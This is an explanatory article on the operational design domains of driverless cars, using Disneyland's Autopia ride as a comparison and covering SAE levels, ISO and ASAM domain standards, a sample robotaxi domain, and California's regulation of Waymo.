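# The operational design domain of driverless cars and the amusement-park comparison

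## The amusement-park comparison and the basic terms of automated driving

A driverless car has hardware and software, together called an automated driving system, that do all the driving with nobody supervising. Companies in several cities already sell rides in such cars, known as robotaxis, but no robotaxi may go everywhere a licensed driver may. Its developer states the conditions under which the system should work, including which roads, up to what speed, in what weather and at what hours. Engineers call these conditions the operational design domain, or operating domain for short.

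A car that cannot read traffic lights or brakes poorly on wet tarmac would be dangerous on open roads. The same car can be acceptable if it may drive only inside an amusement park, on a road that the owner laid out for it, because fewer things can happen to it there and fewer people are in its way.

The reasoning is sound, within limits. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) makes the same point without the amusement park: a driving system that is safe on a highway in clear weather may still be unfit for city streets or a storm. Scientific American's *To Make Autonomous Vehicles Safe, We Have to Rethink "Autonomous" and "Safe"* applied the point to policy in 2018, the month after a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian. Many people were then asking for stronger safety rules, the simplest being one strict test for every automated vehicle. The essay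 argued that this blanket approach could lose some of the benefits of automated vehicles and even make them less safe.

But the amusement-park comparison also suggests features that are not part of the reasoning, such as a fence, a ticket gate and a single owner. Whether a robotaxi has any of these, or an equivalent, is a question of fact.

### Autopia

The comparison has a literal example in Autopia, a ride that Disneyland in California has run since the park opened on July 17, 1955. Visitors drive small petrol cars around a miniature motorway. According to Disneyland's *Autopia* page, the safeguards are front and rear bumpers, a guide rail under the cars, and cars that slow when the driver eases off the accelerator. The steering wheel works only within the slack that the rail allows, so a child who turns it hard left still follows the track.

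Sources disagree on how fast the cars go. The fan site AllEars, in *Tomorrowland Autopia Tomorrowland Disneyland*, gives a maximum of 7 mph, Parkz's *Autopia Overview* gives 10.4 km/h (about 6.5 mph), and Park Savers gives about 11 mph. The highest figure may date from the original fleet, since Hagerty's *65 years ago, kids of all ages couldn’t wait* (2020) reports that a governor held the 1955 cars to 11 mph. At any of these speeds, the car moves at a running pace.

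The main track had no centre rail until Disney added one in 1965. Bob Gurr, who styled the cars, says in AllEars' *DISNEYLAND AT 70* that the designers left it out because they wanted the track to look like a real highway. He describes drivers on opening day leaving their own section, joining another and meeting oncoming cars head-on. Children hung their hands over the side and caught them against the kerb, and Gurr took one boy to first aid who was holding a handful of his own teeth. By that evening, only two of the 40 cars still worked.

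On that first day, the cars were already confined to the park and had governors on their engines, but they still hurt people. A boundary protects people outside it, while the safety of those inside depends on the bumpers, the speed and the layout of the road. Even with the rail, riders still get bumped. AllEars warns that inexperienced drivers may ram the car in front and suggests that people with back or neck trouble think twice. D23's *Autopia*, an entry from Disney's fan club, complains that riders keep treating it as a bumper-car ride. "Acceptable" here means that the bumps are mild and that riders expect them.

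### Six features of the park

Taken apart, the comparison contains six claims. A robotaxi could match some of them and fail others.

1. A physical barrier holds the car in. Autopia's rail does its work whether or not the driver is paying attention. Disney plans to retire the petrol engines in early 2027, and Laughing Place's *Disney Legend Bob Gurr Shares New Details* (2026) reports that the new cars will draw power from the track and carry no batteries of their own. A car like that would presumably stop as soon as it lost contact with the track.
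2. The operator controls the surroundings. Disney laid the road and chooses how many cars are on it. No lorry, cyclist or burst water main turns up unannounced.
3. Speeds are low. The energy of a moving car grows with the square of its speed, so a car at 35 mph carries 25 times as much as the same car at 7 mph.
4. Everyone inside chose to enter. Riders queue, and they must be 54 inches tall to drive alone.
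5. The boundary stays put. When Disney merged two Autopia courses into one, it closed the ride from September 1999 to June 2000 to do it.
6. One party owns both the car and the park, and so there is one party to blame.

People who work on automated driving have long been tempted to control the cars' surroundings. Mind Matters News (2019) argued for "virtual rails", which are sensors and beacons placed in the environment to alert cars to the shape of the space around them. Its example is a car park in Stuttgart where Bosch and Daimler used such technology to let suitably equipped cars park themselves. A bolder approach is to train the people around the cars. The roboticist Rodney Brooks picked out a news story in which Andrew Ng, a former executive of the Chinese technology company Baidu, argued that training bystanders to anticipate the cars mattered more than building a perfect driving system.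 This would be harder than installing beacons in a car park, because nobody is in a position to train every pedestrian in a city, and pedestrians, unlike Disney's riders, have not agreed to take part.

The fixed boundary looks doubtful for a different reason. Autopia has only one domain, and its cars never leave it. Fraunhofer's *Safety Implications of transitioning through ODDs* starts from the expectation that cars will have to support larger operating domains on their way to full autonomy, and considers what happens when a car passes through several domains during a drive.

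Ownership affects regulation as well as blame. According to The Regulatory Review's *Amusement Park Regulation's Bumpy Ride* (2022), the US Consumer Product Safety Commission oversees rides that travel from state to state but leaves rides at fixed sites to the states. The parks' trade association counts 44 states that regulate parks and six with no state oversight. Such light regulation may be tolerable where one company controls the ride, the land and who enters, but a robotaxi company owns its cars and not the streets they drive on.

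### Who does the driving

The standard vocabulary for driverless cars comes from the Society of Automotive Engineers' *J3016* (2018). One of its central ideas is the dynamic driving task, the moment-to-moment work of driving in traffic: steering, accelerating, braking, watching the road and responding to whatever appears. Choosing the destination is not part of it. Another is fallback, which means that somebody has to take over the driving, or the car has to come to a safe stop, when the system fails or the car reaches the limit of its operating domain.

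SAE sorts systems into six levels according to who does the driving task and who provides the fallback.

| Level | Driving task | Fallback | Operating domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Person | Person | None applies |
| 1 | Person, with help on either steering or speed | Person | Limited |
| 2 | System steers and controls speed; person watches the road | Person | Limited |
| 3 | System | Person, when the system asks | Limited |
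| 4 | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | Unlimited |

The most important distinction is between Level 2 and Level 3. Level 2 is driver assistance, so a person must keep watching the road and remains the driver, however well the car steers. From Level 3 upwards, the car has an automated driving system. NVIDIA's *What Is A Robotaxi?*, a chip supplier's glossary, treats this as a difference in kind because it changes who is responsible for the vehicle. The levels also describe design rather than behaviour. Under ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, the joint international edition of the standard, a person's role is the one the system was designed for them to perform. If someone watches a film in a Level 2 car, the car is still Level 2 and that person is still the driver, but is neglecting the role.

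At Level 3, fallback and the operating domain depend closely on each other. The Gradient's *Are Self-Driving Cars Really Safer Than Human Drivers?* says that a person in a Level 3 car may read a book but must be able to take over within 10 to 60 seconds of a request. A crash could easily happen in that time, so the article suggests choosing a domain where a ten-second delay is reasonably safe, such as a slow traffic jam on a highway. Restricting the domain makes up for the delay in the fallback, much as keeping a car inside an amusement park makes up for a weakness in the car.

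Every robotaxi service now running is Level 4. The cars cannot be Level 3, because nobody is at the wheel to take over, and they are not Level 5, because a Level 5 car could go anywhere and each service keeps to a stated area. Understanding AI's *Tesla's robotaxi strategy looks a lot like Waymo's* describes the same kind of limit on Tesla's service in Austin, which stays inside a geofence, a boundary on the car's digital map, and is supported by remote operators.

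SAE defines Level 5 as having no such limits. ISO's *Road Vehicles*, the international standard for specifying operating domains, also describes a Level 5 domain as unlimited and applies mainly to Levels 3 and 4. The benchmark is still a competent human driver, so a flooded road that would stop a person may also stop a Level 5 car. Showing that a car had reached Level 5 would be very hard. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) points out that nobody can list every conceivable driving situation, so testers aim to cover the essential scenarios in the original design. If the design includes everywhere, it is hard to see where that list would end. After a run of serious crashes in 2018, Mobility Engineering's *Silicon Valley Summit Refines Autonomous Safety Thinking* reported that some at a safety summit no longer considered Level 5 relevant.

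Level 4 domains vary in how closely they resemble an amusement park. The Stuttgart car park counts as Level 4, as do the low-speed vehicles on predefined routes that ISO (2021) covers in a separate standard. A U.S. Department of Transportation review found that low-speed automated shuttles were restricted to protected, less complicated environments and cruised at around 10 to 15 mph. Navya, a French manufacturer, markets its shuttles to theme parks and claims in *A revolutionary driving* that they need no particular authorisation on private sites. The amusement-park comparison is almost literally true of vehicles like these, but a robotaxi in city traffic, which is also Level 4, faces very different hazards.

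### The operating domain and the safe stop

SAE defines the operational design domain as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or a feature of one, "is specifically designed to function" (quoted in BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)*, 2023). These conditions include restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, and may also require certain traffic or road characteristics to be present or absent.

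Two examples in Standardland's *ODD*, a glossary of standards, show how much operating domains can differ. One system works only on fully access-controlled freeways, in slow traffic, in fair weather, with good lane markings and no construction. The other works anywhere inside a defined area, but only in daylight and at no more than 25 mph. Only the second has a boundary that could be drawn on a map. A car in the amusement park has to cross the boundary to get out, but a car can also leave its operating domain because conditions change around it, as when rain starts or traffic speeds up on the freeway.

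For this reason, an automated driving system must detect when the conditions it was designed for no longer hold, which no Autopia car ever had to do. Under guidance from the University of York, a developer must demonstrate that the vehicle drives safely within the defined conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. If the developer cannot show enough safety within those conditions, York advises considering further restrictions on them. A domain exit is the moment when the actual driving conditions stop matching the domain. A system that misses it may carry on driving in a situation nobody designed it for, even if there is no fault in its ordinary driving.

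The safe state is either a handover to a human driver or a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state that the car reaches when it cannot or should not continue the trip. Autopia had a crude mechanical precursor in 1955. Hagerty quotes a *Road & Track* description of a tripping device under the chassis that applied the brakes at the end of the ride. The car did not have to recognise that the ride was over, and there was always a safe place to stop. A robotaxi has to recognise when to end the trip and find a safe place to stop, sometimes while in a lane with traffic behind it.

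### What the evidence can show

Standards and rules can establish what a company has committed to. They show what speed a car may reach, who may redraw the boundary and how easily, and who is responsible for the car and who for the road. Like the SAE levels, they describe intended behavior, and a car can still violate its written limits.

Engineering design is mainly relevant to the barrier and to control of the surroundings. Without a rail, a robotaxi depends on its maps, sensors and software to keep it within its operational design domain. Examining the design can show how they do this and what failures would let the car leave, but not how often those failures happen.

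Crash investigations and recalls show actual failures in detail. They can establish whether a car left its domain or crashed well inside it, and whether the injured person was a passenger or someone who never agreed to take part. A single case can be important because cars running the same software may share the same fault. But the evidence is one-sided. According to a comparison of robotaxis in Wuhan and San Francisco from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, a few rides can show that a system is unsafe but not that it is safe.

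Judging how safe robotaxis are requires crash statistics from whole fleets, compared with a human benchmark, which is the crash rate of human drivers adjusted to the places and roads where the robotaxis drove. These statistics can show whether the cars remain safe at higher speeds and within a wider boundary, and how safe people outside them are. They are least useful for judging the barrier that keeps a car inside its operational design domain, because an exit that happens once in many millions of miles barely changes an average, even if the result is severe.

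## What a written operating domain contains and who approves it

A written operating domain with vague conditions is of little use to anyone except its author. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC, 2020), an industry group, published a sample domain for a robotaxi in downtown Detroit. Its one-line summary gives the weather as "fair", but the table beneath it allows light rain and light snow.

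### The vocabulary of conditions

ISO 34503, published in August 2023, is the main international vocabulary for operating domains. It sorts conditions into three classes. Scenery elements are things with a fixed position, such as zones, lanes, signs, junctions and road surfaces. Traffic lights and drawbridges are included because they stay in one place, even though they change. Environmental conditions are weather, airborne particles, light and wireless connectivity. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the car itself, including its speed.

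A developer may describe a domain in general terms, but under the ISO standard, naming an attribute includes all its subcategories, so a domain that allows "rain" also allows a cloudburst. If the system can handle only light rain, the developer has to specify that, as less than 2.5 mm an hour. One condition may also depend on another, as in ISO's example of a car that may drive at up to 70 km/h in dry weather and 40 km/h in rain. A limit can also include a time allowance, such as up to two minutes of heavy rain.

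Several other documents overlap with this standard, including the British specification PAS 1883, which preceded it in 2020 and contributed to it. BSI, the British standards body, has since rewritten PAS 1883 as guidance on applying the ISO text, with more examples, according to its *Operational design domain implementation of BS ISO 34503:2023 guide* (2025).

AVSC's lexicon, also from 2020, is mainly meant to help developers explain their domains to the public and to road authorities. Ford, Toyota, Uber and five other companies contributed to it. AVSC advises starting from named streets on a map instead of classes of road, because planners apply labels such as "arterial" inconsistently. It also defines everyday weather words with numbers, so moderate rain means 0.11 to 0.30 inches an hour.

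OpenODD is a computer-readable format for operating domains. ASAM, a standards body for automotive development tools, released version 1.0.0 in April 2025 (ASAM, 2025). Engineers can store a domain as a file that a simulator reads, or convert the file to a spreadsheet for colleagues who don't read code. University of Warwick's *Autonomous vehicle safety standard concept enables tests needed to be road ready* describes the practical aim, which is that a local authority could find out whether a particular vehicle may drive in its area.

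ISO also distinguishes three domains that people tend to confuse. The operational design domain is the set of conditions the driving system is designed for. The target operational domain is the place where someone wants to use the system, including the weather and traffic there. The current operational domain is whatever surrounds the car right now.

The standard is not entirely clear about how the place relates to the system's domain. In one passage, ISO expects the place to contain more than the system can handle, but a few lines later it expects the system's domain to cover everything in the place. A buyer should want the second, but the first is probably the usual case, since ISO concedes that no practical description will cover everything that can occur on a real road. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (Shakeri, 2024) criticizes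 earlier definitions for relying on ambiguous terms and proposes formal ones.

### Combinations of conditions

It's tempting to read a domain as several separate lists, one of roads, one of weather and so on. It is really a set of allowed combinations. Suppose there are *n* attributes, and attribute *i* can take any value in a set *V*ᵢ. A situation is then one value from each set, and the domain *D* is a subset of all the situations:

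*D* ⊆ *V*₁ × *V*₂ × … × *V*ₙ

Whether the car may drive itself here and now depends on whether the present situation belongs to *D*.

An example from ASAM's earlier concept paper for OpenODD shows why a written domain needs to specify which conditions can be combined. One system drives on motorways at up to 130 km/h, in sunshine only. Another drives on urban roads at up to 50 km/h, in sunshine or rain. A car with both systems may drive on either kind of road and in either kind of weather, but not on a motorway in the rain. Separate lists of permitted roads and permitted weather would allow that combination.

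Ten attributes with three values each give 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations, not counting what other road users might do. ASAM wants each combination to be classified as either inside or outside the operating domain. ISO's two-minute allowance for heavy rain is one way to relax a strict limit and still get a yes or a no.

The writer must also decide whether conditions that the description doesn't mention are inside or outside the domain. ASAM calls a description restrictive if they are outside and permissive if they are inside. A blank permissive description would therefore allow everything in the vocabulary, including lanes too narrow for an ordinary car. The terms are easy to mix up because a restrictive description mostly lists what the car is allowed to do.

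ASAM recommends the restrictive default for a description as a whole. Every vocabulary omits some real conditions, and developers cannot design a system specifically for a condition nobody foresaw. This default makes the document longer, since the developer has to name everything the car is allowed to encounter.

Under one of ISO's rules, however, a domain that names a zone, such as a geofenced district, includes everything inside that zone unless the writer explicitly excludes it. A developer who writes only "downtown" has in effect written a permissive description, which includes roadworks and floods.

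A restrictive default, which excludes any condition the description does not list, does not help the car detect those conditions. If cattle get loose on a city street, they may be outside the domain, but the car still has to detect that they are not on the list.

### A domain for an imagined robotaxi

The following domain is modelled loosely on AVSC's Detroit sample.

1. **Default:** any condition missing from this list is outside the domain.
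2. **Roads:** mapped downtown streets, including underpasses, with a posted limit of 35 mph or less.
3. **Light:** daylight, or darkness with working street lamps.
4. **Weather:** dry, or rain of less than 2.5 mm an hour.
5. **Surface:** dry or wet, with no standing water.
6. **Speed:** up to 35 mph in dry weather and 25 mph in rain.
7. **Traffic:** cars, lorries, buses, emergency vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, at junctions with signs or working traffic lights.

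At eleven o'clock at night, with the street lamps on and rain falling at 1 mm an hour, the car is inside its domain and may drive at up to 25 mph. No line mentions rain at night, but lines 3 and 4 each allow one of the two conditions, so together they allow both. That would be a mistake if the developer had tested rain only by day and darkness only in dry weather, because neither test would have revealed the glare of headlamps off wet tarmac. A conditional line, such as "rain in daylight only", would fix this.

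The car may have no way to tell a rainfall rate of 1 mm from one of 3 mm. AVSC cautions that a label such as "moderate rain" does not mean that the car measures rainfall. The label stands in for how much the rain obscures the sensors and gives people a rough idea of when the service will run. AVSC adds that such terms may be unsuitable for judging afterwards what the car should have done. This is a serious weakness if a regulator wants to treat the domain as a promise.

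A water main bursts on a sunny afternoon and floods an underpass to knee height. The road is on the map, the light is good and the weather is dry. Only the condition in line 5 fails, but that is enough to put the underpass outside the domain, even though nobody has moved the boundary on the map. A car that inferred the state of the road from the weather would wrongly treat the underpass as inside the domain.

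Line 5 is also too vague because it copies the Detroit sample, which gives no depth for "standing water". Read strictly, it would require the car to stop at the first puddle. ISO requires an objective measurement for each attribute, so a depth in centimetres would be better. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas in May 2026 because its cars were entering flooded streets.

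A police officer is waving traffic through a red light on a dry afternoon. The street is on the map and the traffic light works. The officer counts as a pedestrian and the patrol car as an emergency vehicle, and line 7 allows both. The driverless car is therefore inside its domain on every line, but it still has to work out that the officer's gesture overrides the red light.

The attributes deliberately leave out what people and vehicles do. In ISO's scheme, a domain gives the conditions, and a scenario adds the behaviour of the people and vehicles in it. AVSC likewise leaves the behaviour of other road users to the safety case, which is the developer's argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. According to the Detroit sample, the system understands all signs and traffic control devices, but this does not cover an officer directing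 traffic.

The developer could add an eighth line excluding junctions where a person directs traffic. The officer's arrival would then count as a domain exit, and the car would look for a safe place to stop, possibly in the middle of the junction the officer was trying to clear. Narrowing the domain makes things worse here. The car needs to be able to obey an officer, and that requirement belongs in a list of required behaviour.

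A similar incident happened on November 6, 2026, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, when Waymo was still allowed to use California's freeways. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, describes a Waymo that tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles running a traffic break, in which officers hold back the traffic behind them. In the footage, an officer swerves in front of the Waymo to slow it down.

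### What a learned model responds to

People write operating domains in terms that matter to them, such as rain, darkness and junctions. Much of a robotaxi's perception comes from machine-learned models, which receive arrays of numbers. In *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, a position paper for the SAFECOMP 2024 safety conference, Ryan and McDermid argue that the conditions under which such a model works may not match the written domain at all.

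A written domain works well in ordinary engineering. A manufacturer builds a component for a certain temperature range, and a simple sensor can detect when the temperature is outside it. A human operator also understands the environment in roughly the way the designers did. A learned model lacks both of these safeguards. The written domain still determines which data the engineers collect and which tests they run, so any mismatch affects the whole process.

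The paper's example is a picture of street art on a building, which the image-recognition program YOLOv5 labels as a bus. A written domain could hardly prevent this error, because the wall might stand on a mapped street in dry daylight, within all seven lines of the imagined domain. Conversely, fog and rain are hard for human drivers, but Ryan and McDermid warn against assuming that the same conditions are hard for a model.

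The usual response is to define the domain more tightly, add unusual cases to the tests and train on more data. Ryan and McDermid think this closes a few gaps, perhaps at disproportionate cost, and may create false confidence. They would instead test the trained model to find out where it works and where it doesn't, then look for protection elsewhere in the vehicle. They would retrain only if a gap was dangerous and nothing else could cover it, partly because retraining can change where the model works and make the safety analysis outdated.

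The paper offers an argument, not an experiment, and acknowledges uncertainty about how feasible its approach is. One photograph mislabelled by a general-purpose image program is little evidence of how often a robotaxi would make such a mistake. A robotaxi can check its cameras against other sensors and a map. But the premise is hard to dispute, and the industry had already conceded part of it. AVSC wrote in 2020 that automated systems will not perceive many of these variables the way humans do. Someone who approves a written domain has therefore approved the developer's description of the conditions, and still needs separate evidence that the trained system works throughout them.

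### Real domains

Public descriptions of real domains are usually much shorter than the ISO vocabulary allows. The table's description of Waymo's permitted area in California draws on CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025) and on Waymo's own description in KTVU's *Waymo in Wine Country?*. The other rows give the limits set by the UN regulation, Mercedes-Benz's German approval and China's first Level 3 permits.

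| System | Date | Where | Speed | Who takes over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, California permit | Area approved November 21, 2025; freeways barred November 11, 2026 | The whole Bay Area, Sacramento, and a continuous area from Santa Clarita to San Diego | Surface streets only | The car stops itself |
| UN Regulation 157, Level 3 lane keeping | In force January 2021; amended January 2023 | Roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, with a physical divide between directions | At most 60 km/h at first, then 130 km/h | Driver |
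| Mercedes Drive Pilot, Germany | Faster version from early 2025 | Motorways, in the right-hand lane behind another vehicle | 95 km/h | Driver |
| Changan Deepal, China | December 2025 | Congested motorways and urban expressways in Chongqing | 50 km/h | Driver |
| BAIC Arcfox, China | December 2025 | Motorways and urban expressways in Beijing | 80 km/h | Driver |

The rows describe different kinds of limits. UN Regulation 157 sets an outer limit for a class of systems, and each manufacturer declares a domain within it. Mercedes stayed well below the permitted 130 km/h. Waymo's row gives the area where the state lets it drive, which can be much larger than the area where a customer can get a ride. When KTVU reported the 2025 expansion into wine country, it was unclear when full service would begin there.

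At least in their surroundings, the Level 3 domains in the table are more like the amusement park than Waymo's is. They are limited to roads that already exclude pedestrians, cyclists and oncoming traffic, while Waymo's permit covers ordinary streets across much of a state.

### Approval in California

A robotaxi company in California needs permission from two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether and where the cars may drive themselves. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether the company may carry paying passengers. After the DMV enlarged Waymo's area in November 2025, the company still needed CPUC approval before it could open in San Diego.

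The developer writes the first version of the operating domain. Under the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, it must identify the domain in its application and certify that it designed the vehicles to be incapable of driving themselves outside it. This requirement is the closest equivalent in these rules to Autopia's guide rail, because the developer has to build the limit into the car.

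The duty has two weaknesses. First, it refers to "areas" outside the domain, a word that fits places better than weather, even though California's definition of the domain, in the older text in Justia's *California Code of Regulations*, also includes road type and speed range. Second, the certificate concerns the car's design. If a car enters a flooded street because it failed to recognise the water, the company can still argue that it designed the car to stay out.

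AVSC argues that an outsider could not check the declared domain. Because the domain depends on the technology and the business plan, it says, outside bodies can only impose particular limits on it, and no third party could establish a complete domain by testing. The companies that wrote this had an interest in keeping control over how the domain is defined. But the claim about testing is plausible, given how many combinations of conditions there are, and it means that a regulator depends heavily on what the developer discloses.

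The California DMV approved new rules on April 28, 2026, that require more disclosure. An applicant must submit a safety case that covers topics including AI safety and cybersecurity, and the DMV may bring in outside experts to review it. According to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test light vehicles for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and then 50,000 miles without one before applying for commercial service. The test miles must cover the intended domain. To change certain terms of an existing permit, a company needs an updated safety case and, for ordinary light vehicles, another 25,000 test miles.

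These distances are too short to prove much about rare events. If a fleet drives 50,000 miles without a serious crash, a standard statistical rule (three divided by the distance) gives 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about one serious crash per 17,000 miles, which would be dangerously high for a human driver. The mileage can show that the system basically works on the roads in its domain, but the rest of the argument has to come from the safety case.

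The 2026 rules also let the DMV narrow a domain after approval by restricting a company's fleet size, locations, speed or operation in bad weather. These restrictions are milder than suspending a company's permits altogether, as the DMV did to the robotaxi company Cruise in October 2023.

On November 11, 2026, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all freeways in the state. Three of the cars had entered a closed construction zone on Route 101 six days earlier, and an incident involving a traffic break had followed the next day. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), the ban will remain until Waymo shows that its cars can deal safely with construction zones and emergency vehicles. Rides on surface streets continue.

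Disney needed months to change the park's boundary, while Waymo's freeway boundary has changed four times in about a year. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports that the company began driving on California freeways in November 2025, withdrew in May 2026 and returned in July, and that the state ended its access in November.

### Approval elsewhere

No US federal agency approves a robotaxi's operating domain. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can later investigate and require a recall. In 2017 guidance, the agency suggested that developers describe their domains, but the safety self-assessments it encouraged were voluntary. The domain is therefore largely a matter for the states. California's freeway order did not apply in Arizona, Florida or Texas, and Waymo chose to stop using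 freeways in those states.

European authorities approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. EU Regulation 2022/1426 extended this type approval to fully automated vehicles, initially in small production runs. The manufacturer describes the operating domain, and the approval authority assesses whether the system can drive safely within it and recognise the domain's limits. Member states can decide where such vehicles may operate, so a vehicle with a valid type approval can still lack permission to drive on any route.

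Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle's authorisation is based on the locations and circumstances in which it is to drive itself. The Act sets a safety standard at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers, and a company or other body is responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives. The government has planned to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027.

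UN Regulation 157 covers only Level 3 lane keeping. In January 2026, a UN working party agreed on the draft of a broader global regulation for automated driving systems. The safety case is central to the draft, and the manufacturer again declares the domain. China's industry ministry has been more specific, approving two named car models for named cities, with a different speed for each.

In all of these systems, the manufacturer proposes the operating domain and the authority accepts, refuses or narrows it. The main difference is timing. European and Chinese authorities review the domain before the car goes into service, while US federal regulators mostly act only after a defect appears. California does some of both.

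### Speed limits inside the domain

Low speed helps make Autopia tolerable, and some real operating domains also limit speed. AVSC's Detroit sample sets a limit of 35 mph, and the Changan's limit is 50 km/h. California's regulators evidently accept that slow vehicles need less testing, since they ask makers of low-speed automated vehicles for 10,000 test miles instead of 50,000.

But the definition of a domain does not include a speed cap, and caps have tended to rise. The limit in UN Regulation 157 rose from 60 to 130 km/h in two years. A car at 130 km/h has about 130 times the kinetic energy it would have at Autopia's 7 mph. Such speeds are defensible because the regulation allows them only on roads without pedestrians, cyclists or oncoming cars. A limit can also vary with visibility, as in an ASAM example where heavy fog lowers it from 80 to 40 km/h.

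California's freeway order shows a weakness in allowing higher speeds on freeways because pedestrians are banned there, since road crews work on foot. In The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, a DMV spokesman gives the reason as repeated entries into active zones where "construction workers, vehicles and equipment are present". The road was still a freeway on the map, but the condition that had justified the speed no longer held.

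### When the public owns the road

An amusement park can remove whatever its cars cannot handle, but a city mostly can't. ASAM illustrates this by comparing the domain of an imagined city with that of an imagined vehicle. The city's traffic can be dense, its weather includes fog and snow, and it allows cyclists but not lorries. The vehicle can handle only light or medium traffic, and it cannot handle fog, snow or cyclists. ASAM concludes that the vehicle may not drive itself there. The city will not ban bicycles to accommodate the car, so the company has to improve the car or keep it out.

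ISO notes that a city council buying an automated service can write its own operating domain, which any bidder's system would then have to match. This gives the council some of a park owner's power, but only as a customer, and residents who are not buying a service have less. KTVU reported in 2025 that after a Waymo killed a well-known neighbourhood cat, a San Francisco supervisor wanted people to have more say over how companies use the technology in their communities.

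CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets* describes robotaxis blocking San Francisco junctions during a blackout and repeated complaints from the fire department about cars entering emergency zones. Under California's 2026 rules, local emergency officials can temporarily close an area to driverless cars by sending companies an electronic boundary. The company must direct its cars to leave the zone within two minutes, and no others may enter. A company that violates these rules can lose part or all of its permit. Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations* dates the emergency provisions to July 1, 2026.

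A fire chief can therefore clear an area for a few hours, much as a park operator clears a track. The order still has to go through the company, so someone there must be available to receive it. The same rules require companies to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. Moon (2026), in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*, reports another California rule that penalises a company whose car obstructs emergency services for more than 30 minutes.

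Separate ownership also makes it harder to assign blame. In California, a police officer who sees a robotaxi break a traffic law can now issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer, which has 72 hours to respond (Covington, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment*, 2026). This makes the manufacturer answerable for the car's driving, but it doesn't settle who is answerable for the information the car relied on. In AVSC's Detroit sample, the developer coordinates with the local transport department and removes work zones from the map as needed. If a crew starts digging without telling anyone, the map is wrong until a car encounters the work.

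## How a car is kept inside its operating domain

A written limit on where a car may operate works only if software or a person enforces it. In older branches of engineering, this was usually a person's job. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) gives the example of a pilot, who is responsible for not flying into extreme weather. Standards could then define safety for a stated environment and leave the operator to stay within it. A robotaxi has no operator on board, so Koopman, an engineer, and Widen, a legal scholar, argue that the definition of safety has to include enforcing the limits. The car should not start a trip outside its domain, and it needs an acceptable response if a sudden change puts it outside the domain mid-trip.

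Waymo itself sets many of the limits that matter from day to day, separately from the approved domain. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing to the CPUC, describes the domain that the DMV approved in November 2025. That domain covers all types of road, all speed limits, all hours, and all rain and fog. Within the boundary on the map, the only condition it rules out for driverless cars is widespread snow or ice on the road. Waymo calls any stricter limits dynamic operating parameters, and it can change them for some or all of its cars. When Waymo stops service in a storm, it is applying its own limit, which it can presumably lift without asking the state.

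Some limits are known before a trip begins, while the car has to discover others on the road.

| Limit | When it becomes known | What applies it | One way it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service area, barred freeways | Before the trip | Geofence and map | The map or the car's position is wrong |
| Service hours | Before the trip | Dispatch software | A trip runs late |
| Storm | Hours ahead, or not at all | Fleet-wide pause | The rain arrives before the warning |
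| Emergency zone | Mid-trip, by message | Temporary geofence | The message arrives late |
| Closed ramp | Sometimes ahead, often on the spot | Map update or the car's sensors | The car does not recognise the closure |
| Standing water | Usually on the spot | The car's sensors | The car misjudges the depth |
| Smoke | On the spot | The car's sensors | The car drives too fast for what it can see |

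### The geofence and the map

Route-planning software typically treats the road network as a graph of short segments and searches for the best chain of segments from the start to the destination. A geofence removes every segment outside its boundary from that search, so the planner cannot produce a route that crosses it. If someone requests a ride to an address outside the boundary, the search finds no route and the trip never starts.

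A detailed map can also set much finer limits than a city's boundary. Waymo's maps mark bus lanes, taxi lanes and railway crossings, and the company says it designed its cars to avoid stopping on the tracks even in slow traffic. The same method can exclude a whole class of road, such as freeways.

A geofence works only if the car knows where it is and the map is up to date. Finding the car's position is usually easier, since the car can compare its surroundings with the stored map. To keep the map up to date, the company has to learn of each change and pass it on to the cars. Under California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the text of the state's 2026 rules, an emergency official may identify a closed area by street address, intersection, coordinates or any other customary description. The company then has to turn a description such as "the corner of Oak and Cole" into a list of road segments and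 direct its cars away from them.

Waymo also says it can quickly route the rest of its fleet away from an unplanned road closure once one car has met it. This works only if the first car recognises the closure and the warning reaches the others before they get there. At least one of these conditions was not met in November 2026, when three Waymos entered the same construction zone on Route 101.

### Limits on the whole fleet

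A storm can affect hundreds of cars at once, but the operator may have hours of notice from a forecast. Waymo told AccuWeather that it monitors forecasts, alerts and live conditions, and may pause service during intense rain or when flash flooding is possible (*Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents*, 2026). In December 2025, it paused its San Francisco service after an official flash flood warning (KTVU, *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*).

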